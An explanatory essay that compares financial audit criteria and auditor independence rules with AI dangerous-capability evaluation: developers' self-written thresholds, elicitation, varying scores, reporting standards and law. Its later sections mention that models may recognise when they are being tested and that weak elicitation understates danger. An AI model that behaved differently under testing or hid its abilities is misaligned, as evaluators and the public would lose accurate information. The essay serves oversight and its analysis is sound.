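# AI evaluation without accepted criteria: where the comparison with auditing breaks

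## How does an audit work, and how do auditors protect their judgement?

An audit is an outsider's check on an organisation's account of itself. A company's directors prepare its yearly financial statements, and accountants from an independent firm examine them and report in writing on whether they follow the accounting rules. Investors and lenders can then rely on the figures more than they could on the company's word alone. Auditing is one form of what accountants call assurance, which also covers subjects other than financial statements, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions or its compliance with a contract.

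Companies that build AI models now let independent organisations test some of those models for dangerous abilities or assess the companies' safety practices. People often compare these evaluators to financial auditors, but the comparison fails in at least one respect. Auditors judge a company's figures against rules that someone else wrote, whereas evaluators have no agreed danger thresholds, test methods or reporting rules to apply, so they often help decide what counts as passing. How much this matters depends on what the rules contribute to an ordinary audit and how auditors protect their judgement while applying them.

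### The parts of an assurance engagement

Suppose a company paid 1,000,000 for its stock, the goods it holds for sale. Demand has since fallen, and the company can expect to get only 850,000 for the goods after selling costs. Its draft accounts still show the stock at 1,000,000.

An auditor who looks into this figure is carrying out an assurance engagement, a job that ends in a conclusion other people can rely on. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards for these engagements. Financial audits have their own detailed standards, and most other assurance work comes under IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which the board published with a general framework for assurance engagements. (ISSA 5000 will replace it for sustainability reports covering periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance*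 (2025).) Under the framework, every engagement has five elements: a relationship between three parties, an appropriate subject, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a written report.

The three parties to an audit are the party responsible for the subject, the auditor, and the people expected to use the report. In the usual case, these are the company, the audit firm, and the investors and lenders who read the accounts. The company may be one of the users but cannot be the only one. Work that an accountant does only for a client's benefit is generally consulting, which has different expectations.

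The subject here is the stock, and the number in the accounts is information about it. The IAASB distinguishes the two because the auditor's conclusion usually concerns the number. For a subject to be appropriate, people must be able to identify it and measure it consistently. Goods with purchase invoices and recent sales meet that condition more easily than a company's future prospects do, because the evidence about those prospects is weaker.

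Evidence in the stock case would include the invoices, the latest sales and the price lists. Such evidence is usually persuasive but not conclusive, so auditors never promise certainty. Their written report offers one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. Limited assurance involves less work and a higher risk, and the auditor reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error.

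In the stock case, the company valued the stock and the auditor checks the valuation. The IAASB calls this an attestation engagement, or a direct engagement if the auditor also does the measuring.

That leaves the criteria. The rule for stock appears in IFRS Foundation's *IAS 2 Inventories* (2026), part of the international accounting standards. A company measures its stock at cost or at net realisable value, whichever is lower. Net realisable value is the price that the company expects to get for the goods in normal trading, after taking off whatever it still has to spend on finishing and selling them. The lower figure here is 850,000. The IAASB defines a misstatement as the difference between the reported information and what a proper application of the criteria would give, so the arithmetic is short:

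1,000,000 − 850,000 = 150,000

The company must also record the write-down as an expense in the period in which it occurs, so the draft accounts overstate profit before tax by the same 150,000. Any competent auditor would find this error, and would have to reach the same conclusion even if they liked the directors or privately thought the rule too pessimistic.

The auditor still has to use some judgement. The selling price is an estimate, so one auditor might put it at 830,000 and compute a misstatement of 170,000, while another might put it at 870,000 and compute 130,000, but neither could accept 1,000,000. The auditor must also decide whether the error is material, meaning it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. It plainly could if the company's yearly profit were 200,000, and probably could not if the profit were two billion. The IAASB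 leaves the threshold between these to professional judgement.

Without the rule, the directors can defend 1,000,000 because that is what the goods cost, as their invoices prove, while the auditor can defend 850,000 as the amount the goods would sell for. Both have the same facts, but they disagree about what a stock figure is for. The auditor may still have the stronger argument, but an objection to the accounts would now express a preference, and the company could reasonably answer that it prefers something else. The IAASB describes a conclusion without suitable criteria as "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding".

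### What makes criteria suitable

Criteria are the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate a subject. They can be as formal as an accounting standard or as simple as an agreed number of committee meetings a year. An auditor has to consider whether the criteria are suitable before accepting an engagement. The IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability.

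Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. Criteria are complete when information prepared under them omits no factor that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. Reliable criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent measurements in similar circumstances. Neutral criteria produce information that is as free from bias as the circumstances require. Understandable criteria produce information that the users can follow.

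The stock rule does well against most of these. A lender wants to know what the goods would raise, the rule takes account of the costs of finishing and selling them, and two auditors with the same sales records will reach similar figures. The rule fits neutrality least well. It leans towards caution, because a company records a fall in value below cost at once but does not record a rise above cost until it sells the goods. However, it does this for every company alike, and an informed reader can allow for it.

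Reliability is the main reason "any competent auditor" would find the 150,000. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) gives its members a practical test of reliability for cases where a law or regulation might serve as the criteria. If two materially different presentations of the same subject could both count as "properly prepared" under the text, the text is probably too vague to use alone. Management then has to write down how it has applied the law to its own business and why, and the auditor reports against both the law and that document. A rule that companies should show stock "at a sensible figure" would fail the test, since there are sensible arguments for both 1,000,000 and 850,000. The IAASB also rules out using vague descriptions of expectations, or one individual's judgement of his or her own experience, as criteria.

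Whether a criterion is suitable also depends on who will read the report and what they need to decide. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one person might measure by the number of complaints the company resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. The two criteria will give different results for the same company. Auditors must again use professional judgement to choose between them and to weigh the five marks against one another.

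An auditor cannot make up for poor criteria by promising less assurance. Limited assurance involves less checking than reasonable assurance, but criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, because reducing the checking does not improve the criteria.

If the auditor finds before the job begins that the criteria are unsuitable, and the parties cannot fix them, the auditor must decline it as an assurance engagement unless the law requires acceptance. If the law does require it, the report must not claim to follow the international standard. An auditor who discovers the problem midway must consider withdrawing, and one who continues must qualify the conclusion, give an adverse one or decline to give any. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the subject, the auditor may report on that aspect alone, but the report may need to make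 clear that it does not cover the whole subject.

### Established criteria and the people who write them

Auditors rarely have to test an accounting standard from scratch against the five characteristics of suitable criteria. The IAASB calls criteria "established" if a law or regulation prescribes them, or if an authorised or recognised body of experts has issued them through a transparent process. It presumes that established criteria are suitable if they are relevant to users' needs and nothing indicates otherwise. It can presume this because experts have already debated the text openly, and the people it would affect have had a chance to object.

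A standard can be widely recognised among experts and still not be precise enough to support a verdict. ICAEW cites ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, as an example. Before an auditor can report against it, somebody has to convert it into specific control objectives for the organisation in question.

Auditors can't presume that criteria written for one particular job are suitable. Nobody outside the job has examined them, and whoever wrote them may have had a result in mind. The auditor has to assess them directly and must reject them if they would lead to a report that misleads its users. The IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users, or whoever commissioned the work, to acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes. Without that acknowledgement, the auditor may have to do more work. If the criteria serve only a special purpose, the report has to include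 a warning that the information may not suit any other.

The IAASB also says that when auditors consider whether an engagement has a rational purpose, they may ask who selected the criteria and how much room there is for bias in applying them. The engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the users chose the criteria or helped choose them.

In financial reporting, a body separate from the auditor sets the criteria. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), not to be confused with the IAASB, maintains the international rules. In 2001 it took over the standard on stock from a predecessor committee, which had issued the first version in 1975. It published a revision in December 2003. Some respondents had objected to a draft that would have exempted certain stocks of farm and forest products and mineral ores. The board also noticed that companies could read a phrase about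 "the historical cost system" as permitting a choice of method, with inconsistent results. According to the IFRS Foundation, it deleted the phrase to make clear that the standard covers all stock without a specific exemption. The deletion is an example of ICAEW's vagueness test, applied by the standard-setter years before any particular auditor and client could disagree over the wording.

The United States has its own rule-writer, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body that draws its authority from the federal securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 sets out the conditions a standard-setter must meet before the SEC may treat its standards as "generally accepted". SEC (2003) reaffirmed that the regulator would recognise FASB's pronouncements as generally accepted in company filings, and said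 it would continue to monitor the board's procedures, capabilities and results. Companies that issue securities fund the board through an annual fee, as the SEC has since described. The law requires the fee, so a company cannot withhold it because it dislikes a rule.

Auditors may comment on draft standards like anyone else, but an auditor facing a client does not write the rule that decides the case. There are good reasons for this. The client usually pays the audit fee, and if client and auditor could set the rule themselves, the client could bargain over it every year. An auditor who had written the rule would also be defending their own work whenever a client challenged it. And readers of the accounts want to compare companies, which they can do only if different auditors apply the same rule.

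### Threats and safeguards

Even when a fixed rule determines the correct figure, an auditor may sign accounts that show the stock at 1,000,000 when it is worth 850,000. The auditor may know the figure is wrong and sign out of greed, friendship or fear, or may not have looked closely enough to notice. To address this risk, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics, which national bodies adopt for their members. The professional body ACCA reproduces the 2025 edition in its rulebook, *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026).

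IESBA starts from five principles: integrity, objectivity, professional competence and due care, confidentiality, and professional behaviour. Parts of its code read like a list of forbidden acts, but no list can foresee every situation, and IESBA is wary of accountants who conclude that whatever the list omits is allowed. So it also sets out a procedure, which it calls the conceptual framework, for situations that nobody foresaw. The accountant identifies threats to the principles, evaluates them, and deals with any that are too serious to leave alone.

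A threat is a circumstance that could compromise the accountant's compliance with the principles. IESBA sorts threats into five categories, and a single circumstance may fall into several.

| Threat | The danger | An example from auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest will sway the auditor's judgement. | The auditor owns shares in the client. |
| Self-review | The auditor will not properly assess earlier work by the same person or firm, and will rely on it. | The auditor prepared the original data behind the records now under examination. |
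| Advocacy | The auditor will promote the client's position so far that objectivity suffers. | The auditor argues the client's side in a dispute with a third party. |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship will make the auditor too sympathetic or too accepting. | A member of the audit team has worked on the same client's accounts for many years. |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure will deter the auditor from acting objectively. | The client threatens to dismiss the auditor over a disagreement about the accounts. |

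IESBA counts a threat of dismissal as intimidation, but it also includes cases where an accountant feels pressured to agree with a client who has more expertise on the matter in question. For example, a finance director with thirty years in the clothing trade might assure a junior auditor that last season's coats always sell in the end.

After identifying a threat, the accountant evaluates whether it is at an acceptable level, using what IESBA calls the reasonable and informed third party test. The accountant asks whether such a third party, weighing all the facts the accountant knew or could reasonably have been expected to know at the time, would probably reach the same conclusions. The third party need not be an accountant but must have enough knowledge and experience to judge the matter impartially. A threat is at an acceptable level if the accountant, applying the test, would likely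 conclude that he or she still complies with the principles.

The accountant has to imagine this third party, using facts the accountant has gathered, so someone whose judgement has already slipped may imagine a third party who agrees with them. IESBA partly addresses this by warning accountants about biases such as anchoring, the habit of clinging to the first figure one hears, and by recommending that they consult other people. It also treats outside arrangements such as complaints systems, regulatory monitoring and disciplinary procedures as relevant to how serious a threat is. The test also has a firmer basis in the stock case, because anyone who can read IAS 2 and a price list can see that an auditor who accepted 1,000,000 had either missed the rule or given way.

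If the threat is above the acceptable level, the accountant has three options. The first is to remove the circumstance that creates the threat, for instance by selling the shares. The second is to apply safeguards, which are actions that reduce the threat to an acceptable level. The third is to decline the work or stop doing it. Sometimes the third is the only option, because the circumstance cannot be undone and no safeguard is strong enough.

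Safeguards have to fit the threat. A reviewer from outside the team may address self-review. Separate teams with separate reporting lines may help when a firm checks a client's information and also sells it other services. Having another firm redo part of the work is the most widely applicable safeguard, and IESBA lists it as a possible response to all five threats.

Suppose the audit firm in the stock case had helped the company estimate its selling prices earlier in the year, before anybody proposed it as auditor. It would now have to rely on its own estimate to judge the accounts, which is a self-review threat. To evaluate the threat, the firm would consider whether the estimate affects the figures on which it must give an opinion, which it does here. Possible safeguards include keeping the people who made the estimate off the audit team, having an uninvolved reviewer check the work, and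 engaging another firm to assess the estimate or redo it. The conditions are stricter if the company's shares trade publicly. The firm may then accept the appointment only if the earlier service stops before the audit period starts and the firm is satisfied that a reasonable and informed third party would consider the threat dealt with. In either case, the firm must record the threat and the safeguards, and reassess them if the facts change.

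For audits and other assurance work, IESBA also requires independence, both of mind and in appearance. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. Either can exist without the other. An auditor who owns shares in the company but still insists on the 150,000 correction has shown independence of mind, but readers of the accounts cannot know this and have good reason to doubt it. An auditor who has no ties to the company but drops the correction because he dreads a quarrel appears independent but lacks independence of mind.

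IESBA prohibits some activities outright, with no weighing of threats. An audit firm may not assume a management responsibility for a company it audits, such as responsibility for preparing the financial statements. The firm may advise the directors on how to value their stock, as long as a suitably skilled person at the company oversees the work and the directors themselves decide the figure that goes into the accounts.

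## What do AI evaluators have in place of accounting rules?

Unlike the auditor who found the overvalued stock, evaluators judging whether an AI model is too dangerous to release have no rule to look up. In late 2026 they work with thresholds that developers wrote for themselves, a changing collection of tests, a voluntary guide to reporting, and laws that mostly require developers to publish and follow their own policies. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, trace many of the field's difficulties to this gap. AI auditors do not yet have the standard tools, metrics and processes that auditors use in finance, healthcare and software.

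### Danger thresholds

The nearest equivalent to the stock rule is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says stronger protections are needed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, each publish a framework of such thresholds. All three frameworks include a threshold for help with biological weapons, so those thresholds can be compared directly.

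Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom most groups need in order to develop new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, which could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

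OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model is at the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is at the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat through laboratory equipment with no human involved. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has a single level for this danger. That level concerns "uplift", the extra ability a model gives to someone who wants to do harm.

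The table compares the entry-level threshold in each framework.

| | Who receives the help | Compared with what | How much help | How much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Not specified | "Significantly help" | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
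| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios | "Uplift" | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

The people in the second column are fairly easy to identify, and an evaluator could recruit some for an experiment. Suppose 200 biology graduates attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. Half of them may use only the internet, and 10 of those 100 succeed. The other half may also use the model, and 25 succeed. The model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, or multiplied it by 2.5. With a large enough sample, another evaluator could repeat the experiment and should get similar numbers.

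Neither number settles whether the help was "significant" or "meaningful". One evaluator could say that a model which more than doubles the success rate has obviously crossed the threshold, and another could reply that three quarters of the graduates still failed at one step out of many. They agree on the facts but disagree about the standard, as the company and its auditor would over the stock if there were no rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, similarly objects that a reader cannot tell from the High threshold whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

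Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools of 2021, but graduates who search the internet today will see AI-written answers on the first page, so a control group would already get some of the help that OpenAI wants to count. For its higher threshold, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore look more dangerous by OpenAI's baseline than by Anthropic's.

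Evaluators also can't test the question directly, because that would involve making a weapon. They have to infer the answer from safer tasks, and developers are open about how much judgement this takes. Anthropic says it cannot specify in high detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is under control, and concedes that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Under an assurance standard, criteria that allowed such differences would count as unreliable.

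OpenAI comes closer to having a pass mark. For its automated tests, it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then considers these scores along with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or an outside assessment. A score that reaches an indicative threshold therefore prompts further investigation but doesn't determine the finding. OpenAI followed this pattern when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities, citing both test results and expert assessments. "Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "has reached", and readers need to know which triggers the stronger protections.

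Numbers in a threshold do not necessarily make it easier to apply. Anthropic has a threshold for models that automate AI research, and one way to cross it is to double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). To apply the threshold, an evaluator would also have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, then judge whether automation was a plausible cause of the difference. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the policy's public change log that ruling out an earlier threshold of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6 took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

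The thresholds also change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The May version revised the threshold for new biological weapons to better match the threat that concerned the company. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in the summer of 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for hacking, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had already said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

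Some revisions improve the criteria. Readers pointed out to Anthropic that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 the company specified capabilities. The IASB removed a similar ambiguity when it deleted the phrase about historical cost from its inventory standard. But the IASB had no inventory of its own to value, whereas a developer that revises a threshold usually has a model approaching it.

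A developer can also change what it promises to do at a threshold. Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. Since February 2026 the policy has listed Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. An evaluator who finds that a model has crossed a threshold must now also ask which list the developer should be held to.

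### How testers arrive at a score

Financial auditors also disagree about estimates, but in the stock example the estimates ranged only from 830,000 to 870,000. Results from different AI tests of the same model can differ far more, partly because of elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, but it may also fail because the testers gave it no web browser, because it stopped too early, or because it put a correct answer in the wrong format. A determined user would fix those problems, so a test that leaves them in place understates the danger.

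OpenAI tries to test at the high end of what an attacker could achieve. It uses the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It still treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

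The number of attempts alone can change a result completely. Suppose a model succeeds at each of a set of tasks one time in ten, and that the attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it will pass about 10% of them. If the testers allow ten attempts and count a task as passed when any attempt succeeds, the expected pass rate is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Evaluators have no accepted rule for whether to report a model's score on one attempt or on several. The same model scores 10% if it gets one attempt and 65% if it gets ten and needs to succeed only once. Anthropic once planned to use the ten-attempt rule, reasoning that a model that succeeds a tenth of the time could probably be improved easily to succeed much more often. A single attempt may be the better measure where a failure would expose the attacker, and several attempts may be better where the user can pick the best result.

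*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects cases in which the same model got very different scores on the same test. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. On one set of hacking tests, outside researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, although METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had already got 0.51 from the same model. That difference of 0.30 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's own scores for Sonnet 3.6 and the newer Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.24.

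Stein-Perlman says he picked these cases because they were bad. He chose them this way because developers publish too little for a systematic comparison. The cases show how large the effect of poor elicitation can be, but not how common it is. In all three, the weaker method made the model look less capable, and so safer. Anthropic noted that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. It also disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

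Evaluators must also decide which version of the model they are testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of several variants of one OpenAI model. The variants shared an underlying model but had different safeguards, and one had no biological safeguards. On a set of requests for help with evading screening, an early variant without the external filters rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Whether it was true that "the model refuses" therefore depended on which variant was tested and when. An audit report avoids this confusion by naming the company and the date of the accounts.

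Evaluators must also choose which tasks to use. OpenAI's framework divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from forming an idea to releasing the agent, and experts write questions about each. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a biology model, lists eight biological tests. Some cover knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, while others require predictions about proteins and viruses. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes newer tests that OpenAI reported a month later for GPT-6.2. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics will support. In another, it carries out parts of a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. OpenAI calls these tests exploratory, which is reasonable for new measures, but an auditor would not yet want to base a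 verdict on them.

Measurement researchers would ask whether such tests are valid. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the main American associations in education and psychology, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. A multiple-choice virology test may be a good measure of what a model knows about viruses but a poor measure of whether it could guide a novice through three months of failed experiments. A test can also be reliable, meaning that its results are consistent, without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too low.

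If every successful attacker must be able to do a certain task, and a model fails it despite good elicitation, that is strong evidence that the model is not dangerous in this way. Anthropic has used basic hacking exercises for this purpose and called them "rule-out" evaluations. If the model passes, the developer learns very little, because an attacker would need to do many other tasks too. Easy tests therefore become less useful as models improve. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one of its biology tests had become too easy to rule anything out. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic did not repeat this warning in its Claude 4 report and simply said that the models were below the threshold.

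OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and high recall (the share of dangerous models that set off an alarm). Calculating either requires a group of models whose danger has been established by other means, and nobody has one. An auditor can compare an estimated selling price with the actual price a few months later, so auditors who keep getting it wrong will find out. But a developer that wrongly judges a model safe may see no sign of the mistake for years, and if it restricts a model it wrongly judged dangerous, it may never find out.

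### What developers report, and what they leave out

If readers cannot rely on a common method, they need to know exactly what the testers did. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, after consulting experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer who follows it explains which threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the results led to the conclusion. The developer also gives the model's results alongside those of a human comparison group.

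STREAM is voluntary and covers only disclosure. A developer could follow it fully and still choose a pass mark that most experts would reject, though the experts could then see the pass mark and object. The later AEF-1 standard covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work, and it does not set a pass mark either.

Developers' reports from the months before STREAM were weakest at the final step, drawing conclusions from results. Stein-Perlman examined the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published for their models in the first half of 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and the company said scores on the fourth were nearing the ceiling. OpenAI did not explain why it placed the model below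 the High threshold given these results, or what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 2.5 Pro safe in this respect because the model did not consistently get users through the key bottlenecks, but the scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests with no human comparison. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold and Claude Opus 4 might not be. It gave marks for many tests but did not explain what most of them meant.

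Stein-Perlman found the same problem with hacking tests. One OpenAI model solved 70% of a set of professional-level exercises, and OpenAI concluded that the model was not dangerous without saying what score would have indicated danger. He accepts that Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, but objects that the company did not publish its thresholds, so readers had to trust its interpretation.

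One commenter under the post partly defended the developers, arguing that the tests leave out abilities that matter in real projects, such as keeping track of work over a long period and learning from it. A model could therefore beat experts on the tests and still be of little use to an attacker, so developers are right to set very high thresholds. But if a high score is poor evidence of danger, a low score is also less reassuring than developers suggest, unless the test covers something an attacker needs. The commenter also could not see why, on this reasoning, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. Another reader asked who gets to decide what counts as a good evaluation. Stein-Perlman himself doubted that the results much influenced what companies did.

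The criticism concerns models from 2025, and at least one developer has since changed how it reports. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and commits to explaining in it its reasoning on each threat and whether it thinks it has crossed the relevant thresholds. In the August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misaligned models sets out a core argument in eight numbered claims and lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An outsider can challenge a single claim, which was hardly possible with a table of scores. But Anthropic states several of the claims in terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which are again matters of judgement, and it does not point to any outside standard for how unlikely is enough.

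### What the law holds developers to

In financial reporting, the law requires companies to follow rules set by others. In AI, companies first wrote their own policies, and legislators then required them to have such policies. According to GovAI, developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer takes account of national and international standards and how it defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Act itself defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single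 incident. It does not specify how capable a model must be to pose such a risk, or which test would show it. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework or for making materially false statements about it, so a developer that faithfully follows a lenient framework is much less likely to be penalised.

California's statutory definition of harm has not replaced the developers' own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people, a much higher bar than the statute's 50. Anthropic says in its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published such a document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. It said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation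 of its approach. An evaluator who starts with the statute will therefore soon end up using the company's own thresholds.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been an outside standard, though lawyers could easily disagree about what is unreasonable. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish a framework and keep to it.

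Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors will have usable criteria for part of that work. If a framework requires a test before every major release, an auditor can check whether the test was done, and any competent auditor will reach the same answer. Anthropic already commits to a third-party review of this sort roughly once a year, and specifies that it will cover procedure and not substantive outcomes. Judging whether the framework's thresholds are in the right place is much harder, and can't be done by checking compliance with the framework.

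European law goes further on method. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Most of the leading developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to test with scientific rigour, including attention to validity and elicitation, and in most cases to bring in independent outside evaluators. They must also define measurable tiers of risk and justify which levels they treat as acceptable. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers' compliance and can challenge what they have done. The Code therefore comes closest to an outside standard, although each developer still proposes its own threshold for acceptable risk.

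ICAEW's remedy for a vague law is a second document in which management explains how it has applied the law. A developer's framework could serve as that document in AI evaluation, but only if it supplies the precision that the law lacks. A framework that refers to "meaningful" assistance does not supply that precision.

### AI auditing beyond the largest developers

There is discouraging evidence on whether evaluators can borrow criteria from people who audit other kinds of AI, such as hiring software or medical tools. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) is a scoping review, which maps what exists in a field without judging how well each study worked. It covers audits of how the parts of an AI system fit together and how the system fits its surroundings. Such an audit might check whether hospital records reach a diagnostic model intact, or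 how doctors use the model's advice.

The team searched six databases in November 2024 and added documents from its own collection, yielding 4,259 in total. Three reviewers screened them and kept 58. Of these, 38 (65.5%, given as "over 66%" in the paper's discussion) put forward a concept or proposal for an audit rather than applying an existing method. The proposals took more than 28 approaches, including scorecards, simulations, protocols and software plug-ins.

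The audits set out to assess 33 qualities, with an average of seven per document and 18 in one. Technical performance was the most common, in 69% of documents, followed by transparency in 57%. Some of the terms overlap, and one paper used "trust" to cover six other qualities, including fairness and safety. Another claimed to audit whole systems for classifying skin cancer but measured only the accuracy of the model inside them, which is a validity problem of the kind described above. About a third of the audits produced a pass-or-fail or other categorical verdict, but at most two documents (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and her co-authors concluded that the audits are closer to evaluations than to traditional audits.

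More than a third of the documents behind these figures concern healthcare, and fewer than 30% deal with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, so few of them resemble a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. The search also ended before STREAM and the EU Code existed. Some of the variety is harmless, because an auditor of hiring software should measure different things from an auditor of surgical robots. The near-absence of established standards is harder to justify, because two auditors of the same hiring software would have little reason to choose the same measures.

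### The criteria against the five marks

The EU Code's rules on method can reasonably be considered established criteria, which auditors may presume suitable, because independent experts drafted the Code in a public consultation. The capability thresholds cannot, and are closer to criteria written for one particular job, so an auditor would have to test them directly against the five characteristics of suitable criteria.

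The thresholds are strongest on relevance, because readers want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They are weakest on reliability. In the laboratory experiment, for example, a rise in the graduates' success rate from 10% to 25% could support a verdict that the model crossed the threshold or that it didn't. The test methods and reporting rules have somewhat different strengths.

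| Mark | Capability thresholds | Test methods | Reporting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Good. They concern harms that readers care about. | Mixed. The tasks are safe substitutes, and their link to real danger is uncertain. | Good. Under STREAM, a developer connects each test to a threat. |
| Completeness | Poor. They leave out how much help is too much, and sometimes the baseline. | Poor. One round of elicitation gives only a lower bound. | Good for chemical and biological tests, if developers follow STREAM. |
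| Reliability | Poor. Evaluators with the same data can reach opposite verdicts. | Poor. Tools, attempts and model variants can change a score several times over. | Partial. Readers can see why two scores differ but not which to use. |
| Neutrality | Doubtful. Each developer writes and revises its own. | Doubtful. Weak elicitation tends to make a model look safer. | Better. Outsiders led the work on STREAM, with advice from companies. |
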